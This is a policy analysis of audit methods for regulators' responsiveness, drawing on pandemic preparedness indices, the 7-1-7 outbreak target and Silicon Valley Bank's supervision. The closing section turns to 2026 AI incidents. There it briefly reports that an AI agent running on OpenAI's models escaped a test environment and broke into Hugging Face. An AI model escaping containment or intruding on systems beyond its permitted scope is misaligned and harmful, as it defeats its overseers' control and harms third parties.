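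The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security launched the Global Health Security (GHS) Index in October 2019 to compare countries' preparedness for epidemics. Researchers used public sources to answer 140 questions about each of 195 countries, much as the 24-country AI assessment did later. The questions covered six categories: prevention, detection, rapid response, health system, compliance with international norms, and "risk environment", which includes political and social weaknesses that make a country more vulnerable. The average score was 40.2 out of 100, and NTI's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019) warned that no country was fully prepared.

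CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps* reported that the United States ranked first, with a score of 83.5, and the United Kingdom second. The United States led four of the six categories but ranked 19th for risk environment. Sixty-eight days after the index's launch, WHO's office in China learned of a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan.

### The early comparisons

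Haider and colleagues compared both sets of scores with how quickly countries detected their first case and how many people died. By 20 February 2020, 26 countries outside China had reported imported cases. Countries with higher GHS scores tended to report their first case slightly sooner, with a correlation of −0.32 (0 means no linear relationship, and −1 or 1 means a perfect one). A country's air links with infected Chinese cities were much more strongly correlated with the timing, at −0.61. The researchers counted days from 31 December 2019 for every country, so their measure partly reflected when the virus arrived rather than how quickly it was detected.

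Countries with higher preparedness scores had reported more deaths per million people by 1 July 2020, with correlations of 0.31 for the GHS Index and 0.37 for the JEE. After Haider and colleagues adjusted for other differences between countries, neither score predicted deaths. The share of the population aged 65 or over did, with each additional percentage point associated with a death rate about 10 per cent higher. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) also found that the index failed to predict responses among the mostly rich members of the OECD.

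The relationship between preparedness scores and deaths also depended on when researchers measured it. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major EU countries and the UK. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per person (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no relationship, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths (−0.55). Anyone who tests an audit score against an event should therefore choose the outcome and the date before seeing the results.

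### How under-reporting reverses a correlation

A country's reported deaths depend on how many people die and on how many of those deaths the authorities identify. Good laboratories and disease surveillance help authorities identify more deaths, and they also raise a country's preparedness score. As a result, the best-prepared countries can look the worst. In the invented example below, better-prepared countries have fewer deaths but count a larger share of them.

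| Country | Preparedness score | True deaths per million | Share counted | Reported deaths per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 2,000 | 9% | 180 |
| B | 45 | 1,700 | 25% | 425 |
| C | 60 | 1,300 | 50% | 650 |
| D | 75 | 1,000 | 75% | 750 |

The score's correlation with true deaths is almost −1, but its correlation with reported deaths is about 0.98. Country D counts more than eight times as large a share of its deaths as country A, so country A's official figures would look worse than country D's only if its true death rate were more than eight times as high.

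The shares for A and D are realistic. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* that countries in sub-Saharan Africa reported about 9 per cent of their COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021, and high-income countries about 75 per cent. After adjusting for income, a 10 per cent higher GHS score was associated with an 11 per cent increase in the share of deaths that a country reported.

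In the same paper, the researchers looked at deaths in the first 300 days, before vaccines were widely available. A GHS score 10 per cent higher was associated with 9 per cent more reported deaths. When they used estimates of all COVID-19 deaths instead, it was associated with 1 per cent fewer deaths, and when they also allowed for age, with 10 per cent fewer. Only the last of these results came close to statistical significance, but the relationship was stronger, and clearly significant, in the first 100 days.

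AI regulators could face the same problem. A country that makes it easy to report AI incidents will record more of them, so an auditor who treated a low count as a sign of good regulation would reward countries that weren't looking for incidents.

### Two large studies, two answers

Two later studies adjusted for both age and under-reporting but still disagreed. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022, published in the Lancet under the name COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators) first estimated how many infections, and how many deaths per infection, each country would have had if it had been average on factors that governments mostly can't control, such as altitude, climate, income and age. They then checked whether the remaining differences between countries matched their preparedness scores.

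In *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) instead used excess deaths, or deaths above the number expected in normal times. They divided each country's excess deaths by the number of COVID-19 deaths it would have had if people of each age had died at American rates. For example, a country with 10,000 excess deaths that would have had 5,000 COVID-19 deaths at American rates has a ratio of 2.

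| | Bollyky and colleagues | Ledesma and colleagues (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 177 | 183 |
| Period | January 2020 to September 2021 | January 2020 to December 2021 |
| Outcomes | Infections per person, and deaths per infection | Excess deaths, relative to the number expected for the country's age structure |
| Scores tested | JEE and 2019 GHS Index | 2021 GHS Index, with a check using 2019 |
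| Result | No meaningful relationship | Higher scores went with fewer deaths (correlation −0.39) |

Before the adjustment for age, the correlation in the 2023 study was 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero. Bollyky and colleagues had already made both corrections, using estimates from the same source, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), so the corrections alone do not show that the early studies were wrong. Their study also allowed for more background factors and split the death toll into two parts. A country that did slightly better on each part might stand out only when the two were combined, which could explain some of the disagreement.

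The choice of death estimates matters more. When Ledesma and colleagues (2023) repeated their analysis with estimates from WHO and The Economist, the relationship between the overall score and deaths disappeared. The estimates differ most where death records are worst. For countries with GHS scores below 40, IHME's figures were generally two to three times WHO's. Ledesma and colleagues reasonably defend the higher figures on the grounds that the other two models seem to rely more on official counts, and post-mortem studies in Africa suggest that those counts missed about nine deaths in ten.

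Even so, the favourable result depends on estimates of unrecorded deaths, which IHME's model derives from other facts about each country. If those facts overlap with what the GHS Index measures, the model could have created part of the correlation. Several of the researchers worked for NTI, which co-produces the index, although they published the results that weakened their case.

Preparedness probably didn't make countries do worse, and it may have helped. But even the favourable correlation accounts for only about 15 per cent of the variation between countries. A parliament in 2019 could have learned little from the score about whether its own country would cope.

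### Trust, and the quality of government

Bollyky and colleagues found that infections were lower where people trusted one another and their government. If the relationship were causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in other people would have reduced infections worldwide by about 40 per cent, and doing the same for trust in government would have reduced them by about 13 per cent. Trust was also associated with higher vaccination rates in middle- and high-income countries. Trust had no clear relationship with deaths per infection, which makes sense if it mainly affects whether people follow advice about avoiding the virus.

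The "if" matters because trusting societies also tend to have less corruption and less inequality. An auditor also can't assume that the finding applies to AI. Public trust helps when millions of people have to change their behaviour, but a frontier AI regulator mostly needs a few companies to change theirs. The Japanese case also showed that a regulator and its industry can trust each other too much.

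The 2023 study points to something similar, the general quality of government. Among the six categories, risk environment had the strongest correlation (−0.59) and was the only one that still predicted fewer deaths with the WHO and Economist estimates. Government effectiveness, a single measure within that category, had a correlation of −0.60 and would have been a better basis for forecasts than the full index score. Measures closer to the work of emergency staff were poor predictors. Exercising response plans had a correlation of −0.12 and emergency response operations −0.03, neither distinguishable from zero.

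This isn't a firm finding either, because government effectiveness didn't predict infections or deaths per infection in the Lancet study. But it fits the American case. The United States had the highest GHS score but only the 41st-lowest death ratio among 57 high-income countries. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) attribute this to different strategies across states, early rules that delayed testing, and mixed messages to the public. The country's 19th place for risk environment in 2019 was a possible sign of such trouble, but high marks in other categories obscured it in the overall score.

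### What changed in the scores

The GHS Index was revised during the pandemic. The 2021 edition has 171 questions, including 31 new ones that, according to the GHS Index website, cover laboratories, supply chains, national policies and government effectiveness. All six categories now count equally by default, although the GHS Index's *Methodology* explains that users can set their own weights. The United States still came first, with 75.9. This score isn't comparable with its original 2019 score of 83.5 because the questions changed, so the 2019 scores were recalculated using the new questions.

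This makes it easier to track a country's progress but harder to test the index, because the recalculated scores for 2019 use questions chosen after seeing how COVID-19 had gone. The scores published in October 2019 were the only real forecasts. Whether the new questions have improved the index can't be tested until a future epidemic.

WHO published a third edition of the JEE in 2022, with 56 indicators instead of 49. The older version may have been better than its COVID-19 results suggest. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* found that JEE scores from 2016 to 2019 did little to predict COVID-19 deaths in 96 countries, but that higher scores were associated with lower mortality from other infectious diseases. Preparations for familiar diseases may help little against a new one. The COVID-19 results also cover only one pandemic, even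 though it tested many countries.

The producers of the GHS Index now stress that it measures capacity and does not predict outcomes. The account of the index's development on its website says it can't predict how leaders will use the capacity they have. That is a fair description of a tool for finding gaps. But it fits poorly with the 2023 study's conclusion that the results confirm the value of preparedness, because successful predictions can hardly count in favor of an index that isn't meant to make them.

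The newest version covers only Africa. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that the continent's average score rose from 32.4 in 2021 to 41.5 in 2026, and that 52 of 54 countries improved by at least one point. These scores don't measure whether those countries now respond to outbreaks faster, which would require comparing the dates of outbreaks and responses.

### Timing real outbreaks

In 2021 the public health expert Tom Frieden and colleagues proposed the 7-1-7 target. Under it, a country should detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the responsible public health authority within one day of detection, and complete the early response within seven days of notification. Comparing a country's handling of real outbreaks with this target is an audit of its responsiveness.

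The target depends on precise definitions, which Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, set out:

- **Emergence** is the day the first known patient developed symptoms. For a disease that is always present, it is the day cases rose above a level set in advance.
- **Detection** is the day anyone first recorded the event in any system.
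- **Notification** is the day a public health authority with responsibility for acting first received a report.
- **Completion of the early response** is the day the last of seven actions was in place. Officials must start an investigation, assess the risk, confirm the cause in a laboratory, begin treatment and infection control, start countermeasures in the community, inform the public, and set up a way to coordinate the work.

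Suppose someone falls ill with Lassa fever on 1 March. A clinic records the case on 6 March, the district health office hears about it on 7 March, and officials complete the seventh action on 17 March. Detection took five days, notification one day and response ten days. The country met the targets for detection and notification but missed the one for response, so it missed 7-1-7 as a whole.

Bochner and colleagues worked with health officials in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda to reconstruct 41 events from 2018 to 2022. Only 11 met the full target for detection, notification and response. Officials detected 22 events in time, notified the authorities of 29 in time, and completed the response to 20 in time.

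| Type of event | Events | Median days to detect | Median days to notify | Median days to complete response | Met all three targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral haemorrhagic fevers | 11 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Vaccine-preventable diseases | 10 | 16 | 0 | 31 | 0 |
| Respiratory diseases | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Food- and waterborne diseases | 5 | 1 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| Insect- and tick-borne and similar diseases | 5 | 38 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
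| Other, such as poisoning | 4 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| **All** | **41** | **6** | **0** | **8** | **11** |

Officials found food- and waterborne outbreaks almost at once but took more than two weeks to complete the response. They took more than a month to notice outbreaks of diseases such as dengue but then acted within days. An overall preparedness score could not have shown these differences. The long response times for measles and similar diseases may be partly due to the work of organising vaccinations, or officials may have treated a familiar disease as less urgent than a haemorrhagic fever.

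The results also show that a response can look fast or slow depending on which step is timed. Officials took at least one response action within a day of notification in 33 of the 41 events, or 80 per cent, but completed all the actions within a week in only 49 per cent. An AI regulator could look similarly quick if auditors measured only the time to its first letter to a developer.

### Where the time went

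The officials explained what had caused delays, and the researchers identified 129 bottlenecks from their answers. The most common detection bottleneck, accounting for 12 of 41, was that health workers didn't suspect the disease or know enough about it. About 60 per cent of detection bottlenecks arose in clinics, hospitals or communities, so an audit of the national health ministry alone would have missed most of them.

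Notification problems occurred most often at district or state level, and their most common cause was a failure to report a case. The most common bottleneck in the response was that money and other resources were not available quickly (9 of 56 bottlenecks), followed by slow laboratory confirmation and shortages of supplies such as protective equipment. Governments can fix these problems. Bochner and colleagues cite an earlier study from Nigeria in which responses became faster after the country set up a revolving fund for investigating outbreaks.

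The method can therefore show a body what to fix, which is one of the four tests for an audit method, and written definitions should help two auditors agree. It is weaker against gaming, because the governments chose the events and their own officials supplied the dates. The researchers left out events with no known date of emergence, detection or notification, though badly handled outbreaks probably leave the worst records. If the date of a response action was missing, they used the latest date they had, which could make a response look faster than it was. Outbreaks that nobody noticed are also missing from the figures.

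The pilot also didn't test whether outbreaks that met the target caused fewer deaths. Speed plausibly helps against something that spreads, but a quick response can still be the wrong one. The 7-1-7 target hasn't been shown to predict outcomes, which the older scores struggled to do. Its advantage is that it measures performance directly, so it relies less on assumptions about whether a plan will lead to action.

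International bodies have adopted the 7-1-7 target anyway. WHO included it in the programme of work it published in 2025, and the Pandemic Fund, which finances preparedness in poorer countries, uses it to track results, according to *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, a study of its use in Thailand. If enough African countries record how quickly they detect and respond to outbreaks, researchers could check whether those whose preparedness scores rose most since 2021 have also become faster.

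### Why AI incidents are harder to time

Outbreaks are common enough for a health ministry to time dozens of them. A frontier AI regulator might handle only a few serious incidents a year, so how often it meets its target can depend mostly on luck. If a regulator handles three incidents and has an even chance of meeting its target in each, there is a one-in-four chance that it will meet all three targets or miss all three. Auditors could pool incidents from several years, but the models and the regulator's staff may have changed completely over that time. They would probably learn more by reconstructing each incident in detail than by calculating the percentage that met the target.

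Outsiders also have more trouble establishing when an AI incident began than when an outbreak did. Investigators of an outbreak can ask patients when they fell ill and check clinic records. When an AI agent breaks out of a test environment, the developer usually holds the logs and may be the only one who knows. It may also take time to decide whether the event was serious or just a software fault. If auditors measure response time from when the regulator receives a report, they will miss any delay by the company. If they measure it from the first news story, a regulator that the company told privately may seem to have acted before the incident began. Auditors need separate dates for when the incident happened, when the company noticed it and when the regulator found out, and they will often have to rely on the company for the first two.

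AI regulators shouldn't copy the numbers themselves. Seven days may be reasonable for a disease that takes days to pass from one person to another, but an AI agent can attack many computer systems within hours. Health officials broadly agree on what an early response to an outbreak should include, while regulators would first have to agree on a similar list for AI incidents. It might include preserving the logs, warning the owners of affected systems and checking whether other developers' models can do the same thing.

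## Silicon Valley Bank: supervisors who had powers and acted late

Outsiders rarely learn when a regulator first noticed a problem, but they can check the dates for Silicon Valley Bank because the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) released much of its confidential file on the bank after it failed on 10 March 2023. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco had supervised the bank jointly with California's state regulator, under authority from the Fed's Board in Washington. These supervisors could read the bank's internal records and order it to change, powers that the British and American AI institutes lack.

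Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, requested a review three days after the bank failed. According to the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023), Fed staff who had not supervised the bank wrote the review in under seven weeks. The Fed's inspector general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) later published their own reviews, which differ from Barr's on some of the causes.

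### The bank's growth and the Fed's response

The bank served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets grew from $71 billion to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94 per cent of its deposits were uninsured, so depositors had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

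Fed examiners can issue a "matter requiring attention", which a bank must fix within a reasonable time, or a more urgent "matter requiring immediate attention". They also rate banks from 1 (best) to 5. If a bank doesn't improve, the Fed can take informal enforcement action by getting it to sign a memorandum of understanding, or impose formal orders and fines. The timeline is based on the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* and its inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023).

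| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2018 | The bank has about $50 billion in assets |
| July 2018 | The Fed raises the threshold for its large-bank supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion |
| March 2019 | Examiners warn that the bank's funding is potentially volatile, but rate its liquidity (its ability to pay out cash) 1 |
| February 2021 | The bank moves to the large-bank group. Examiners tell it to expect enforcement action over its technology, which the Fed later drops |
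| May 2021 | The old team issues its last ratings for the bank: 2 overall and 1 for liquidity |
| 2 November 2021 | The new team issues six findings on liquidity |
| November 2021 | The Fed postpones the new team's first ratings by six months |
| 31 May 2022 | Examiners issue three urgent findings, on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| June 2022 | The Fed's surveillance team warns about the bank's unrealised losses on bonds |
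| 17 August 2022 | The Fed downgrades the bank to 3 overall and 2 for liquidity |
| 15 November 2022 | Examiners issue a finding that the bank's interest-rate model is unreliable |
| 14 February 2023 | Staff name the bank in a briefing to the Board on rising interest rates |
| 8 March 2023 | The bank announces a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital |
| 9 March 2023 | Customers ask to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits |
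| 10 March 2023 | Another $100 billion of requests are pending, and California closes the bank. It has 31 open findings, about three times as many as its peers |

Once the run began, Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had far less time than Washington Mutual's had in 2008, when that bank lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days. Their main chance to act was in the 16 months after the liquidity findings. Nobody can show that firmer action then would have saved the bank, but it would have given the managers a stronger reason to raise cash while they still could.

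### Why the supervisors were late

The reviews give several causes, which call for different remedies.

| Cause | Evidence | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Too few staff hours | Scheduled hours fell by over 40 per cent from 2017 to 2020 | Structure |
| Rules that lagged growth | The bank's first stress test by the Fed was due in 2024 | Structure |
| Weak escalation rules | No measurable point at which examiners had to act | Structure |
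| Misjudged risks | In August 2022, examiners still saw the bank's bonds as a source of safety | Ability |
| A change in supervisory policy | Staff felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks | Will |
| A habit of gathering more evidence | The Fed postponed ratings to build a stronger case | Will |

The staffing problem came partly from planning hours with a model designed for small banks. For 2020, the model recommended 3,920 hours of supervision, with 2,880 for credit and only 50 for liquidity, the risk that would cause the bank to fail. The San Francisco team spent 6,872 hours in total, but one interviewee there called the model's recommendations "a detrimental handcuff". Hours rose to 24,719 in 2022, but the Fed still didn't finish an enforcement action. More staff earlier might have helped, but a shortage of hours can't explain the delays of 2022.

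Recruitment was also slow. The San Francisco Fed asked for 12 more people in March 2021, and the Board approved the last six posts in June. The team's leader was still adding key members in August 2022. The Federal Reserve found that the team had 15 full-time employees that December, fewer than the 20 planned.

The Fed's surveillance team flagged the danger nine months before the bank failed, but the examiners responsible for the bank did not act on the warning. They had also postponed a full examination of interest-rate risk until the third quarter of 2023 to review governance and liquidity first, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*. An auditor who checked only whether the Fed could foresee the danger would have rated it well.

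The main disagreement is about policy. Barr's reviewers blamed looser rules adopted after a 2018 law and a shift in supervisory culture under the previous vice chair, Randal Quarles. Examiners had no written instruction to hold back, but many said in interviews that they felt they needed more proof than before. The law firm Davis Polk points out that the inspector general did not blame a less assertive culture under Quarles and blamed the looser rules only for the period when the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets.

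The two reviews differ on why supervisors dropped the 2021 enforcement action. Barr's reviewers wrote that staff gave up because they felt policymakers would not pursue it. The Federal Reserve OIG wrote that supervisors decided, after talks with Board staff and California officials, to monitor the bank's progress instead. The first account suggests a lack of will, while the second could describe an ordinary judgement that turned out badly.

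In testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023), a critic of Barr's review offered another explanation, that supervisors had been "plenty assertive" but about compliance processes instead of the risks that sank the bank. The inspector general's finding on interest rates partly supports this. But processes and risks are not always distinct. One of the November 2021 findings concerned the bank's plan for raising emergency cash, and this process mattered in the bank's last days, when it could not move bonds quickly enough to borrow against them from the Fed.

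Supervisors were already in the habit of waiting before Quarles changed policy, though his policies may have made it worse. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, bankregblog doubts that the delays can be traced only to the late 2010s, and the Fed's own history supports that view. The Federal Reserve cites a 2009 outside review for its New York bank, which found that a "consensus-driven culture" caused delays. In 2011 the inspector general studied 35 failed banks and found that many examiners had identified the main risks without acting in time.

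### Ability and will

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) published a general account of this problem after the 2008 financial crisis. *The Making of Good Supervision* (Elliott, Narain and colleagues, 2010) argued that supervisors need both the ability and the will to act. Rules were not enough, because somebody had to say no to profitable banks in good times, when bankers, politicians and the public would have preferred leniency. The paper drew on 120 country assessments, and more than a third fell short of standards in a number of areas, according to the IMF (2015).

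The table compares the paper's conditions with the evidence from Silicon Valley Bank. Some of the conditions for the will to act also appear in *It's Hip to Be Square* (Viñals 2010), an article by one of the paper's co-authors.

| | Condition | Silicon Valley Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Legal authority and room to respond quickly | The Fed had both |
| Ability | Enough stable funding to keep skills current | The Fed's supervision staff shrank by 3 per cent from 2016 to 2022, while bank assets grew by 37 per cent |
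| Ability | A clear strategy | The strategy depended heavily on a bank's size, and too little on how fast it grew |
| Ability | Clear decision-making | San Francisco could set ratings, but in practice sought agreement from Board staff |
| Ability | Good relations with other agencies | The Fed and California examined the bank jointly, but both had to review the memorandum |
| Will | A clear mandate | The Fed was responsible for the bank's safety and soundness |
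| Will | Independence, with accountability | Staff felt pressure from policymakers to go easier on banks |
| Will | Skilled staff | Until 2021 the examiners had little experience of large, complex banks |
| Will | An arm's-length relationship with industry | The bank's chief executive sat on the San Francisco Fed's board |
| Will | An effective partnership with banks' boards | The bank's board often treated findings as a compliance exercise |

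Staff skill affects a regulator's will to act, because examiners who understand a bank's models are harder to talk out of a finding. The chief executive's seat on the board of a regional Fed bank looks bad, though directors of those banks have no role in supervision, and Barr's reviewers found no unethical behaviour by supervisors. ABA Banking Journal's *Watchdog report finds flaws in Fed's supervision of SVB* (2023) reports that Fed officials considered removing the chief executive but did not. This is at most weak evidence of regulatory capture, which investigators documented much more fully in Japan.

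Six months after the bank failed, *Financial Stability Needs Supervisors With the Ability and Will to Act* (Adrian, Melo and colleagues, 2023) repeated the IMF's argument that supervisors need both the ability and the will to act. The distinction is useful, but most of the conditions for will are structural, such as a mandate or legal independence. They make firm action more likely but don't show that it happens, since a regulator could meet all of them and still wait for another examination before acting.

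### Looking for will in the case files

The Fed already audited its supervisors every year. Board staff graded the San Francisco Fed's supervision on a four-point scale, and from 2019 to 2022 every grade they gave its regional-bank and large-bank programmes was one of the top two, "Strong" or "Effective". In 2022 they rated its large-bank programme "Strong" and praised the Silicon Valley Bank team for "superior ability". The Federal Reserve notes that the same Board staff took part in the decisions they were grading. An auditor with no part in those decisions could have made three measurements from the files before the bank failed.

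The Fed published the date of each of the 31 findings, so anyone can easily calculate how long each had been open.

| Age on 10 March 2023 | Open findings | Marked for immediate attention |
|---|---|---|
| More than two years | 7 | 3 |
| One to two years | 8 | 2 |
| Six months to a year | 6 | 3 |
| Less than six months | 10 | 4 |

The median age of the findings was 283 days. One finding that required "immediate attention", on fixing technical vulnerabilities, had been open for 1,010 days. An auditor visiting at the end of August 2022 would have seen at least nine findings more than a year old. Some problems take years to fix, and most of the oldest findings were about technology, which didn't cause the failure. The ages show that the Fed tolerated delay, but not which risk mattered most.

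The six liquidity findings had been open for 493 days when the bank failed, and no enforcement action had followed. The Fed spent more than seven months drafting a memorandum, partly because the draft had to pass through the San Francisco Fed, two parts of the Board's staff and the California regulator. Ratings also slowed down: the round that began in September 2021 took 344 days from the start of the examination to the report, compared with 136 to 156 days for the previous three.

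Auditors would need to define each step before timing it. GAO dates the downgrade to June 2022, but the bank's board heard the ratings on 21 July and the formal letter followed on 17 August.

**How often staff advice is overruled.** In early 2021, examiners considered lowering the management rating and planned a memorandum, but neither went ahead. That autumn they proposed a lower liquidity rating, but the Fed postponed it. In November 2022 they proposed a lower rating for interest-rate risk, which the Fed planned to issue in early 2023. In each case, the action examiners first discussed was stronger than what the bank was told. This doesn't prove that superiors overruled the examiners, since the examiners took part in the decision to postpone the lower liquidity rating.

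A count of rejected proposals would also miss those that staff never made because they expected a refusal. As with Japan's nuclear regulator, auditors could look for these in private interviews and early drafts.

A regulator could improve all three measures without supervising any better, for example by closing findings as soon as a company promised to act, or by combining five findings into one. Auditors should check a sample of closed findings to see whether the company fixed the problem. They should also calculate the same measures for companies that did not fail, because three years of delay at one failed bank means less if delays at sound banks are routinely as long.

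These measures would also suit the AI Office's private dialogue with developers. The Office supervises so few leading companies that an auditor could review every serious case.

### Rules that force a decision

GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) concentrated on escalation. It found that the Fed gave examiners ten factors to consider before recommending enforcement, including the number of open findings, but did not say what number was too high. Fed officials replied that fixed criteria would limit examiners' discretion when new risks appeared. That concern is reasonable, but a rule can require examiners to decide whether to recommend enforcement and still leave the choice to them.

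The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises other banks, adopted a rule of this kind in August 2023. If a serious finding is still unresolved after one examination cycle, its examiners must consider enforcement or explain in writing why they are not recommending it. The FDIC had also acted late at Signature Bank, where it had left liquidity recommendations open since 2018 and took enforcement action only the day before the bank failed.

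GAO also wants Congress to require regulators to act when a bank's liquidity or management deteriorates, as it had suggested in 2011. Existing law forces them to act as a bank's capital falls, but Silicon Valley Bank's holding company had more capital than the average for similar banks at the end of 2022. FDIC officials warned that factors from past crises might not matter in the next one. That would be an even greater problem for AI. A deadline for deciding what to do about an open finding would stay useful longer than a fixed technical threshold.

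### What the Fed changed afterwards

In 2023 Barr promised faster and more forceful supervision, and the law firm Arnold & Porter, in *Federal Reserve, California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation Reports on Failure* (2023), expected tighter rules to follow. The Board accepted the inspector general's seven recommendations, including one to involve the large-bank team earlier when a bank is growing fast. It also agreed with GAO's call for measurable escalation criteria in March 2024, but that November it neither agreed nor disagreed with two further GAO recommendations.

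The direction changed in 2025, when Michelle Bowman succeeded Barr as vice chair. That autumn the Fed announced plans to cut the staff of the Board's supervision division by about 30 per cent, to roughly 350 people, by the end of 2026. These figures exclude the regional Fed banks, which employ most examiners. In new operating principles, the Fed also told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less effort on processes and documentation.

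The Fed also changed its ratings for large bank holding companies in November 2025. A company can now count as "well managed" even if one of its three components is rated "deficient-1", the second-lowest grade. In August 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's holding company was rated deficient-1 for governance and had passing grades for capital and liquidity, so it would have counted as well managed under the new rule. The bank itself still would not have, because of its separate rating of 3.

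Bowman and other supporters say the changes correct the preoccupation with process that critics identified in 2023. Barr, who stayed on the Board as a governor, has warned that staff cuts and weaker supervision will make it harder to act before problems grow. Both sides can cite Silicon Valley Bank, whose examiners neglected interest-rate risk and were thinly staffed while it grew. The changes could lead examiners to focus on more important risks, but neither a smaller staff nor a more lenient rating would make them act sooner on what they find. The dates in the next set of case files would show whether examiners are acting sooner.

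## AI incidents of 2026: timing how authorities responded

Public records give enough dates to time how authorities handled three AI events of 2026, although no AI authority has opened its case files as the Fed did. In January, users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, were making sexualised images of real people. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it thought was too good at hacking to release generally. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

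### Four response intervals

Each interval starts on the day of the first public report and ends at one of four steps:

- The first official statement is the first on-the-record comment by an authority with some responsibility for the problem. "No comment" doesn't count.
- The first formal step is an investigation or a demand for information under a named law. Auditors should use the day the authority acted, which may be days before the press found out.
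- The first binding measure is an order that somebody has to obey, such as a block, a recall or a fine.
- A change in the rules counts from the day the new rule applies. Auditors should also note when legislators adopted it and when it entered into force, to see where the time went.

The 7-1-7 target for disease outbreaks counts from an earlier point, the outbreak's emergence, but outsiders seldom know when an AI incident began. Even the first public report can be hard to date. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* puts the intrusion on the weekend of 11 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had broken in, and OpenAI said on 21 July that the agent ran on its models. The AI Office sent its first information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, the lawyer for model providers. (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory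 Powers* gives 29 August, but a Commission spokesman had already confirmed the requests by the 26th.) That was 44 days after 11 July, 39 days after Hugging Face's announcement and 34 days after OpenAI's. The 39-day figure fits the definition, but the 34-day figure is fairer to a regulator that didn't know which company to ask until OpenAI's announcement.

Sources disagree on when Anthropic disclosed similar incidents. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* dates the disclosure to Thursday 30 July, and AP dates it to Friday 31 July. Commission officials first commented on that Friday, either the day after the disclosure or the same day. The discrepancy matters little for responses measured in months.

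### Grok: existing laws and a new ban

Complaints about Grok's images built up around the turn of the year, so 1 January is only an approximate start. Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did the same a day later. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act on 12 January, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, followed on 3 February, according to the lawyers Heywood and Znaty. In January the European Commission opened a formal investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* reports.

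These authorities had two advantages. They already had laws that covered online platforms, and they could see much of the evidence on X.

EU legislators also changed their rules by adding a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material to the Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments to the AI Act. The adoption dates below come from Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #34* (2026), and the publication date comes from McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up*.

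| Step | Date in 2026 | Days from 1 January |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiators reach a political agreement | 7 May | 126 |
| Parliament adopts the final text | 16 June | 166 |
| Council adopts it | 29 June | 179 |
| The EU publishes it | 24 July | 204 |
| It enters into force | 27 July | 207 |
| The ban applies | 2 December | 335 |

Eleven months is quick for EU legislation, partly because the ban was added to a package the Commission had proposed in November 2025, before the scandal, mainly to simplify the Act. The package also had broad support in Parliament, which adopted its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. The interval therefore shows how fast the EU can add a ban to a bill that is already under way. A ban that needed its own bill would probably have taken longer.

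More than a third of the time, 128 days, passed after the law entered into force on 27 July. Companies need some time to comply, but an auditor who stopped counting on that date would be treating people as protected before they were. Counting the whole package as the EU adapting to new evidence would also be generous, because the same amendments delayed the rules for many high-risk systems, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

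### Mythos: who could examine the model

Because Mythos was a warning rather than an accident, which authorities could test the model mattered more than which opened an investigation. Anthropic announced it on 7 April and gave access only to selected organisations. The UK institute has a voluntary collaboration with Anthropic, and the safety documents for the Mythos and Fable models list vulnerabilities the institute found. An auditor would want to know when the institute first received Mythos, because such a collaboration can give testers a model before it is announced.

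Within days, the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Fed called in the heads of large banks to discuss the danger. CAISI already had a testing agreement with Anthropic.

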